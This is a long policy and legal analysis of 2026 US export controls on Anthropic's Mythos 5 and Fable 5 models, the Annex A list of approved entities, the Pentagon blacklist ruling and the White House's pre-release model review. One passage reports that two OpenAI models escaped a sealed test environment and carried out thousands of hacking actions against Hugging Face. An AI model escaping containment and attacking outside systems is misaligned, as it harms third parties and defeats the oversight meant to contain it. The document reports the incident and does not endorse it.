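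Legion could have pointed to Lutnick's letters. On June 26, he wrote that he could "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, as Axios reported, and on June 30 he again reserved the option of restoring them. It would also have helped that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that export controls can keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The government would have answered that Anthropic's commitments had resolved the problem and that a future order would involve different facts. Legion seems to have had a fair chance of keeping the case going, but it had its model back and little reason to pay for more litigation.

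The order lasted 18 days, which is too short for a full court case, and each withdrawal removes the customers' reason to sue. Commerce could therefore repeat the order without a court ever ruling on its legality.

### Would sanctions law have worked better?

IEEPA, the statute in the tariff case, is also the basis for most American economic sanctions. Once the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block or regulate many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department's sanctions office has already used IEEPA to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. Under sanctions law, Treasury can restrict a service without calling it an export, which avoids a problem with the June order.

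Harvard Law Review nonetheless calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis for the order. Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology seems a poor fit because it was designed for imports and because agencies using it are expected to identify which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, a label that would be strange to apply to Canada.

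IEEPA also exempts informational materials, under a provision known as the Berman Amendment. It protects the flow of books, films, news and similar works across borders, even to countries under sanctions. In 2020, two federal judges relied on it to block Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok, reasoning that people used the app to share such materials. Legion argued that a model and its answers are informational materials too.

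The argument is plausible for a model's answers, since most are text that a person could have written in a letter. But a model writes its answer after the customer asks, whereas people on TikTok share videos that already exist. The Harvard essay describes the exemption as covering *preexisting* materials, so the government could distinguish a model's answers from TikTok videos on that basis. The exemption also has exceptions, including one for certain exports that the government controls on national security grounds.

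In section 4817(b)(4), Congress wrote that the Secretary "may not control under this subsection" any technology described in IEEPA's list of exemptions, which includes informational materials. Lutnick relied on that subsection for the June order, so the limit applied to the order. The essay is therefore not quite right, in the case of that order, to call the Berman Amendment a limit that the EAR lack.

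An *ultra vires* claim must rest on a specific prohibition, and "may not control" is one. A future plaintiff might therefore have a stronger case arguing that a model's answers are informational materials than objecting to the lack of a comment period, even though the latter is the more obvious defect.

### The ruling on the Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic did go to court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk," and it won on most points. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and violated the statute it relied on.

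The government's evidence was very weak. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The memo warned that Anthropic might tamper with its models during military operations, but the company showed that it has no access to a model after the Pentagon deploys it, and the government largely gave up the point. The only remaining argument was about "trust," which the memo connected to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" about a contract just after the Pentagon had formally declared the company a threat.

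Some of her reasoning would apply to an export order. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security but still examined what officials had said and done. On due process, she found that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic could make the same complaint in a case about the June letter. Officials would have a better answer there, because they had learned of the jailbreak only a day earlier.

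Retaliation would be harder to prove. Anthropic would have to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the order, and the government could then try to show that it would have acted anyway. In the Pentagon case, the President and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly attacked the company's politics on the day they announced the ban. In June, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That complaint is also about trust, but it concerns how the company handled a reported flaw, not what it told newspapers. Hegseth celebrated the export order, as Rozenshtein notes, but did not issue it.

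The ruling does not decide whether the June order was lawful. Lin interpreted a procurement statute, and several of the claims Anthropic won were under the APA, which cannot be used to challenge an export order. She also rejected the company's one *ultra vires* claim, which was about the President's directive. Another district court would not have to follow her, and NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the decision.

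### What Commerce could have done instead

BIS's simplest alternative was a narrower letter requiring a license for any account that Anthropic had reason to connect with military intelligence in the listed countries, and for customers in those countries generally. This would have fit section 744.22 much better. But it would not have stopped a GRU officer who successfully posed as a customer in Poland, so officials who thought the danger extreme would have found it inadequate.

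Commerce could also have published a rule, which BIS can do quickly. A worldwide requirement is not unlawful in itself. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security* describes an interim final rule that imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, some advanced chip technology and certain 3D-printing equipment. Unlike the June 2026 order, that rule publicly defined the items it controlled, and the definitions applied to every company that made them.

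Mayer Brown suggests the temporary 0Y521 classification, a faster version of the same thing, which would have required BIS to describe the models of concern in technical terms. BIS had already used the series for AI in January 2020, when it controlled certain neural-network software for analyzing satellite and aerial images and required a license for every country except Canada. An entry for models with Mythos 5's hacking abilities would have covered a rival's model with the same abilities, and other developers could have read it. But officials believed they had only an afternoon, and it is hard to specify what made Mythos 5 different in that time.

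A temporary letter followed within weeks by a 0Y521 entry might have met both needs. Commerce could also have completed the process in section 4817, which would have given later interim letters a stronger legal basis. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions the State Department's arms regulations as another possible authority. Congress preserved that authority in section 4817(g), but using it would mean classifying as a weapon a model that millions of people use for spreadsheets and homework.

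Each of the Commerce routes would have fixed a flaw in how the government chose its target, but none would have made a Canadian's prompt an export. To treat the prompt as an export, BIS would have needed either a new definition that a court would accept or the Remote Access Security Act.

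## How does a list of approved entities work?

An access list names the organizations that may use a model while others have to wait. The Commerce Department attached one, Annex A, to its June 26, 2026, letter to Anthropic. Commerce kept its license requirement for Claude Mythos 5 but removed it for the organizations on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long kept other lists, some of approved companies and some of restricted ones. Those lists have published procedures, and comparing them with Annex A shows how much of the annex was improvised.

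### What Annex A changed

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the exemption, which covered "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees," along with Anthropic's own foreign national employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the listed organizations "certain trusted partners." The letter did not mention Claude Fable 5, which stayed under the original order.

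Export licenses usually come with conditions, but the passages that reporters quoted from the letter set none for the listed organizations. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks," the chance that the model would reach someone else. He also relied on unspecified safeguards, which may have included duties for the listed organizations, such as keeping records of who used the model.

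Reports differ on the size of the list. Semafor reports more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, while GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models* cites a Wall Street Journal story that mentions dozens of companies and partners. Many on the list were Fortune 500 firms, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026). Anthropic described the approved entities as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers." *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which companies were on the list.

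The list seems to have left out many of Anthropic's existing partners. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, according to Wingrove and Metz. Some were foreign, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that every organization approved on June 26 was American.

Commerce approved the names, but who proposed them is not publicly known. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since it knew which organizations already used Mythos and had given the government a list of partners in the spring. Nordqvist wrote that the administration had not explained how it was selecting organizations.

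### The American company that needed no license

Suppose a water company in Iowa wants to check its control software with Mythos 5, and everyone who would use the model is a US citizen working in Iowa. That would involve no export, so Anthropic could lawfully have given the company access on June 13 without a license or a list of approved entities.

In practice, the water company had to be on the list. Anthropic said on June 26 that it was restoring access for "the approved set of providers," and it did not offer Mythos 5 to other American organizations. Axios reported that export controls stayed in place for every organization the administration had not explicitly approved. Legally, the controls applied only to those organizations' foreign users and offices.

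Anthropic had reasons to go further than the law required. It still could not reliably identify foreign users, but the list made this much less of a problem. The exemption covered a listed organization's foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to ask about a user's employer, not their immigration status. Anthropic had also always reserved Mythos 5 for selected partners and was still negotiating for the return of Fable 5, so it had little to gain from testing the limits of the order.

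This arrangement is worse for the water company than an ordinary refusal, because the company would have no official decision to challenge. Commerce could say it had never prohibited the company from using Mythos 5, and Anthropic could say the government had approved only the organizations on the list. The government also gained influence over which Americans could use a model in their own country, a power that export law does not give it.

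### A utility, an engineer, a contractor and a subsidiary

The reported wording of the June 26 letter is short and doesn't settle every case. In a hypothetical example, an electric utility in Ohio is on the list and wants to use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the software that runs its power stations.

One of the utility's engineers is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Under the letter, she can use the model because she is a foreign national employee of a listed entity. She can probably also use it while visiting her family in Pune, since the exemption covers exports and does not specify where an employee must be. It is less clear whether she could use it if a staffing agency employed her and assigned her to the utility, because the quoted text does not define "employee."

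The utility also hires a small American security firm to test its network. The firm is not on the list, so the exemption does not cover it or its staff. Its American analysts in Ohio never needed an exemption, although Anthropic would not have given the firm its own account. Its Polish analyst is still a foreign person under the June 12 letter. If he types prompts into the utility's account, he is doing what the letter was meant to prevent. If he only reads a report that the model wrote about the network, whether the letter covers this depends on whether a model's output can be an export.

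It is also unclear who would be responsible for the Polish analyst's access. The June 12 letter was addressed to Anthropic, so the license requirement fell on Anthropic, not the utility. But the EAR separately prohibit dealing with an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or will occur, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. A careful utility would therefore not let the analyst use the model.

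The utility's German subsidiary is a separate company under German law, which makes it a foreign person. Its engineers work for the subsidiary, not the utility, so if Annex A listed only the parent, the exemption probably did not cover them. The annex may have included subsidiaries, but that is not clear from the quoted sentence. If the utility had opened an office in Munich without forming a German company, the staff there would be its own employees and the exemption would seem to cover them, even though the risk of letting the same people use the model would be the same.

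### Three other lists

#### The validated end-user program

BIS created the validated end-user program in 2007 for companies in China and India that regularly buy controlled American goods, such as chemicals and electronic components. An approved company can receive specified items without a separate license for each shipment. BIS extended the program to data centers in October 2024. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End-User Program FAQs* and the regulations, it works like this:

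1. The company applies, or an exporter applies for it. The application describes the company's ownership and business, lists the items it wants and the sites that will use them, and explains how it will keep track of them. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a promise to follow the rules and to let American officials inspect.
2. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviews the application. Under BIS rules, it considers whether the company has used such goods only for appropriate purposes, how well it has complied with US export controls, and which other companies it has ties to. It also looks at the export controls of the company's own government.
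3. The committee decides within 30 days of circulating a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* shows that approval must be unanimous. An agency that disagrees with the result can take the matter to a more senior committee.
4. BIS publishes the company's name, its approved sites and the items each site may receive. The company cannot move an item to another of its own factories unless BIS has approved that factory too.
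5. The company keeps records, reports important changes and admits inspectors. Companies that reexport items to it must also report to BIS every year on what they sent.

A company that is denied approval can still receive goods under ordinary licenses. The government can also nominate a company, and the company can decline.

The program would have settled the case of the German subsidiary, because BIS approves particular sites. It would also have taken much longer than the Annex A process. The 30 days begin only once the application is complete, whereas Commerce approved more than 100 organizations within two weeks of its first letter to Anthropic.

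#### The UAE list

In July 2026, two weeks after the Annex A letter, BIS loosened controls on exports to the United Arab Emirates through a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Exporters still need a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on a published list of approved entities.

The list has three parts. One covers UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors. Another names two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. The last names eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and extends to their subsidiaries. BIS thus expressly addressed both contractors and subsidiaries, which the quoted sentence of the Annex A letter left open.

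Other companies can apply. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within five days of the decision. BIS judges each application by American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to follow the rules and its record of doing so. Approval does not override the bans on military-intelligence and other dangerous uses in Part 744 of the EAR.

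The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's introduction, the two must reapply if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define that term.

#### The Entity List

The Entity List, by contrast, names foreign companies, institutions and people that exporters need a license to supply with specified items. BIS often refuses these licenses. It can add a company to the list if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. The same four departments decide on additions.

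A harmless company that BIS leaves off an approval list loses access to something useful, whereas exporters can usually keep supplying a dangerous company that BIS leaves off the Entity List. Approval lists therefore suit technology so dangerous that officials would rather shut out many harmless users than let in one attacker. The Entity List suits ordinary trade, in which most customers are harmless and officials know of a few who are not.

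| | Annex A | Validated end-user program | UAE list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None published | Past use, compliance record, ties to other companies | US security and foreign policy interests, including compliance record | Specific facts pointing to a threat to US interests |
| Publication | None | Names, sites and items | Names and what each may receive | Names and which items need a license |
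| Conditions | None in the quoted text | Approved sites and uses only | No uses banned by Part 744; further terms for some items | Those in any license BIS grants |
| Monitoring | Apparently left to Anthropic | Inspections, records and annual reports | A BIS officer in the UAE; records for some items | Mainly by exporters, who must check the list |
| Removal | By the Secretary, "at any time" | By majority vote | By amending the rule; two approvals expire | By unanimous vote |
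| Appeal | None known | Written request with new information | No special procedure | Written request to be removed |

The committee needs a unanimous vote to approve a validated end user but only a majority to remove one. It needs only a majority to add a company to the Entity List but a unanimous vote to remove it. In both cases, disagreement among the departments works against the company. The June 26 letter left one official to decide both additions to Annex A and removals from it.

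### What a list does well

A list lets the government approve some users before it has decided whether a model is safe enough for everyone. In late June, officials and Anthropic had not yet agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for the public, but they could still agree that an electric utility was unlikely to attack the power grid. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass emphasized that the department had reached this point in two weeks.

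Those weeks without the model mattered to defenders. Ruwitch reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model* that, according to Cisco's head of security, Anthony Grieco, Mythos had helped his team scan 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks. Grieco estimated that the same work would have taken more than eight years with other tools. Even if that estimate is too high, a company like Cisco loses a lot from a month without the model.

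A list also makes it easier to find out who misused a model. If someone breaks into a bank with a technique that only Mythos 5 could plausibly have found, investigators can start with the roughly one hundred organizations on its list, instead of Fable 5's hundreds of millions of potential users. Each listed organization has a reputation to protect and would probably try to stop its staff from sharing accounts.

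A model is also easier to monitor than a chip. A BIS inspector has to visit a factory to see what happened to a machine. Anthropic runs Mythos 5 on its own servers, so it can look for suspicious requests and close an account within minutes. But this leaves a private company to judge its customers' intentions. Reddie warns that AI developers are becoming "de facto gatekeepers" even though their commercial interests do not always match the public's. A developer might hesitate to report a large customer, for example, so a list that relies on the developer's monitoring needs some outside check.

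### Where lists go wrong

#### Favoritism

A company on Annex A could use a security tool that its competitors could not, and Lutnick could remove the company from the list whenever he chose. Such a company has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration. There is no public evidence that officials chose the names for political reasons. But without published criteria, an excluded company can't check whether officials treated it fairly.

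Officials have weighed other interests when deciding on BIS's other lists. When BIS announced the UAE approvals, it also said that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to invest in American AI infrastructure. BIS did not explain how it chose the eight American companies, which do not include Anthropic. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that an interagency committee had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek and over 100 others to the Entity List, but that the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

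Congress told Commerce to use export controls for foreign policy as well as security, so defenders of these decisions can argue that bargaining with the UAE or China is part of Commerce's job. This argument is weaker for Annex A, whose only stated purpose was to keep a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands.

A better defense of the secrecy around Annex A is that hackers could use a published list to choose which accounts to steal. That risk is real and may justify withholding the names, but it does not justify withholding the criteria. According to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks complained at a House hearing in July that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Commerce could have answered much of that complaint by publishing a paragraph on how entities qualified.

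#### Small and foreign defenders

Large companies are easier for officials to check, so a list made in a hurry will probably favor them. A rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need Mythos 5 just as much as a Fortune 500 bank, but may have no one in Washington to ask for it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that while the full ban was in force, technology leaders complained in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders." Defenders who were not on the list could still make that complaint after June 26.

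The usual answer is that small organizations benefit indirectly. When Cisco finds and fixes a flaw in its own products, the hospital gets the fix in an update. This protects software the hospital buys, but not a program its own staff wrote or a network they set up badly. It also doesn't help the volunteer, unless a listed company happens to examine the volunteer's code.

Foreign defenders were in an even weaker position because the list included no foreign organizations. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. It also argues that excluding foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need to handle a shared crisis. Officials could reply that they were opening access in stages, and they did later discuss access for partners abroad.

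#### Entries that go out of date

A list of approved entities can become outdated as companies change owners, employees and contractors. Commerce withdrew the underlying controls four days after issuing Annex A, so that list had no time to become outdated. If it had lasted for years, a listed company might have been sold to a foreign owner and kept its access, unless Commerce noticed or someone was required to report the sale.

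A list of refusals goes out of date differently, because new companies appear that nobody has added. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls this the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global. An exporter who checks the list today may therefore not find a company that officials have already judged dangerous.

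### How to write a better list

If Commerce had to write Annex A again, it could keep the speed and borrow most of the missing parts from its other lists.

The new list would need a published test of who qualifies. The test should depend on what an organization does, such as running critical infrastructure or maintaining software that many others rely on, not its size. The hospital and the volunteer could then argue that they qualify. They would also need somewhere to apply and a deadline for an answer, as in the UAE rule, and a short explanation if they were refused.

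The letter should say whether approval covers subsidiaries, contractors and agency staff. A few sentences on this would have resolved most of the Ohio utility's problems. One workable approach is to cover anyone who works under the utility's supervision and uses an account it controls, and to make the utility responsible for them. This would include the Polish analyst, so officials worried about contractors might prefer the stricter UAE approach and require separate approval.

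Each approval should also expire, perhaps after six months, unless the organization confirms that its ownership and use of the model have not changed. Expiry dates make the organizations that benefit from the list responsible for keeping it current. The added paperwork is hardest on the small organizations that the published test is meant to help, so the renewal form should be short.

Who should decide is a harder question. A committee of four departments makes favoritism less likely, because no single official can approve a friend or remove a critic. But if approval must be unanimous, any department can block an applicant, including the Pentagon, which was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary approve organizations alone in an emergency, but those approvals would lapse after a month or two unless the committee confirmed them by majority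 vote.

Even a well-written list under export law would not give Commerce authority over the water company in Iowa. The list can only exempt people from a requirement that never applied to Americans using a model in the United States. To decide which Americans may use a model, the government needs either a different statute or the developer's cooperation.

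## Is the government's review of new models voluntary?

The government's review of new AI models is officially voluntary, but refusing it would probably be a serious risk for a leading American developer. President Trump set up the review on June 2, 2026, by signing Executive Order 14409. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by the end of the month OpenAI had limited the release of its new model at the administration's request. Critics say this amounts to licensing. The White House denies that, but by mid-October it had not published the framework that officials wrote under the order.

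### What the order provides

The order covers models that are good at hacking. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model," based on a classified test of its "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered. Because the test is classified, a developer can't determine for itself whether a model qualifies, whereas under the 2025 rule on model weights it could do so by counting the operations used to train the model.

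Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer that takes part would go through roughly these stages:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days. Officials have to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
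3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners," organizations that will get the model early, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model to those partners.
5. The developer releases the model to the public. The order has no rules for this stage.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners," though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer gives officials a model on September 1, the partners might get it on October 1, and the public only after the partners have used it for a while. The whole process could therefore take much longer than 30 days.

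The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This provision is meant for organizations like the Iowa water company that had no way onto Annex A. But nobody can enforce the order in court, so the water company could not sue for access, and a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 60 days.

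The order's licensing clause is narrower than it seems. Under it, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a license requirement, but they keep their other powers, which a later clause expressly preserves. Commerce's letter of June 12 relied on export law, so it did not violate the order.

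Within a week, critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) credited it with the framework of a workable system but objected that the system was not mandatory. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objected that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The two objections are compatible, because a voluntary system leaves gaps if developers decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Officials with wide discretion may fill those gaps by pressuring companies.

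### How the government came to approve partners

Before June, AI companies mostly chose who got their most dangerous models early. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak for its cybersecurity model. The administration already had some influence, since it had approved Anthropic's list of Mythos partners in the spring. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed earlier to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models for testing before and after release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May.

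#### GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time it had made such a request of an American company before a model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy staff made the request. The framework did not exist yet, so the request could not have been part of the process the framework was supposed to set up.

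OpenAI released the model on June 26 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Quartz (2026) quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the approval was "customer by customer." If the memo is accurate, officials could veto individual customers. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government," which could mean that OpenAI simply told officials who they were.

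CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a "green light." The company released the model to everyone the next day, 13 days after the preview. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive," according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the changes made the model safer, the review helped, regardless of why OpenAI agreed to it.

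OpenAI has described its cooperation as voluntary, but it was reluctant. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and that the company wrote that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default." The Information reported that Altman also told staff a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. He may have feared an export order, or thought that a short review would reassure officials.

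#### Gold Eagle and the list of trusted partners

On July 14, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order had called for. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a collaboration between industry and the Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense. Under the order, it is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and help distribute fixes.

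More controversially, the clearinghouse may also put the White House in charge of which companies can use new models, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One source said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* concluded that, if these accounts are right, the government had acquired "de facto distribution authority" over frontier models without legislation.

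This would go further than the request to OpenAI, because it would be a standing arrangement for every developer. But the claim rests on anonymous sources, and the order's text does not support it. The clause that created the clearinghouse does not mention access to models. Another clause makes the choice of partners a joint decision.

In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify. By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership in the program might be one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Judging by the case of GPT-5.6, developers most likely propose partners and officials can reject them, but neither the White House nor the order confirms that officials have this power.

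### What officials wrote under the order

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the document they discussed as a draft, so the companies may not have seen the final version.

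The public knows about the framework's contents mainly through people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. "National security risks" could cover much more than the hacking test in the order, and might include a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology.

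Axios' sources also said that during the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. They said officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A test of an early version may reveal little about the product customers will get. But if officials find a serious problem in a nearly finished model, the developer has little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

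A review just before release also comes too late to prevent the damage a model can do while its developer is still testing it, before the 30 days begin. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its top models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions over a few days.

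#### Open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) first reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it. Axios' sources added that the framework doesn't restrict open models after release. That fits the export rules, which generally stop applying to weights once they are public. Mitchell's sources said officials might add open models later.

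At the time, open models were less capable than the best closed ones, so their lower risk gave some reason for exempting them. The exemption could also help American companies compete with Chinese developers of open models. But any pressure the review creates then falls on a few companies. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, complained that the framework "concentrates the uncertainty" on them, TechCentral.ie reported.

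#### Why secrecy matters

Officials have defended the secrecy on national security grounds, and some people in the industry say that the framework will keep changing as the technology develops. National security is a good reason to keep the test secret, but not the rest of the program. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." A Russian intelligence officer could learn something useful from a list of hacking tasks that the government considers dangerous, but it is hard to see what he would gain from knowing which office a developer should call or how long officials have to answer.

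Keeping the framework secret also favors the companies that attended its preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. An uninvited start-up cannot easily tell whether its next model will need a review, while OpenAI and Google can ask the officials they met. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed a public records request for the document, arguing that the agencies involved have no executive privilege.

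The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to the framework, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

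National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick jointly lead the review, according to *White House Calls AI Giants to a Closed Meeting* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language article in the business outlet Yicai. Lutnick also signed the June 12 letter to Anthropic. A developer that declines the voluntary review would therefore be refusing a group that includes the person who can impose export controls on it.

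### Does this amount to licensing?

No known law or rule requires an American developer to let the NSA test a model before releasing it in the United States, and the executive order has no penalty for refusing. A license requirement makes it unlawful to do something without permission, so the review is not licensing in the ordinary legal sense.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this misses how the system works. In his view, the administration now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, which together are "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime." Hammond's right-leaning think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the writer called the order a disguised licensing system when Trump signed it,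 and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The best evidence for this view is what Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House in July. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that developers who stray from the order's pathway now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models, according to S&P Global. Kessler, whose agency would use those tools, connected them to a process that is supposed to be optional, although a defender could say he was simply describing the agency's powers.

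Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a kind of soft compliance system. She said a company cannot really refuse once officials decide that its model is a national security risk. The legal weaknesses of the June 12 order do not help a developer much. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days and no court ruled on the order, so another company could expect to lose weeks of sales even if it had a good case.

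Anthropic has less freedom than its rivals because Lutnick's June 30 letter tied the end of the controls to the company's promises about future releases. If Anthropic now declined to cooperate on a release, Commerce could cite the letter as a written warning.

#### The White House's answer

A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that companies take part in testing and meetings by choice, and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies." The word "entirely" is hard to accept, because Commerce had made such a decision for Anthropic a month earlier and Lutnick had spoken of approving Fable 5.

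The White House could more easily defend a narrower claim, that the June order does not show that the government punishes developers who decline to submit a model. Anthropic had not refused a review before Commerce acted against it, and says it had invited officials to test Fable 5's safeguards.

Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. They were signing testing agreements before anyone had used export controls on a model, and CAISI's testers may find flaws that a developer would rather fix before hackers discover them. On July 21, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini mentions no restriction on that launch. If the government were licensing every model, Google's partners would probably have gone through the same kind of approval as OpenAI's.

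| | Export license | Review under the order | GPT-5.6 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to ask first? | Yes | No | The White House made a request, and OpenAI agreed |
| Who decides? | BIS, with other departments | NSA decides which models count; developer and government choose partners | Officials approved partners one by one, according to Altman's memo |
| How long does it take? | Generally up to 30 days, but with no binding deadline | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | 13 days from preview to public release |
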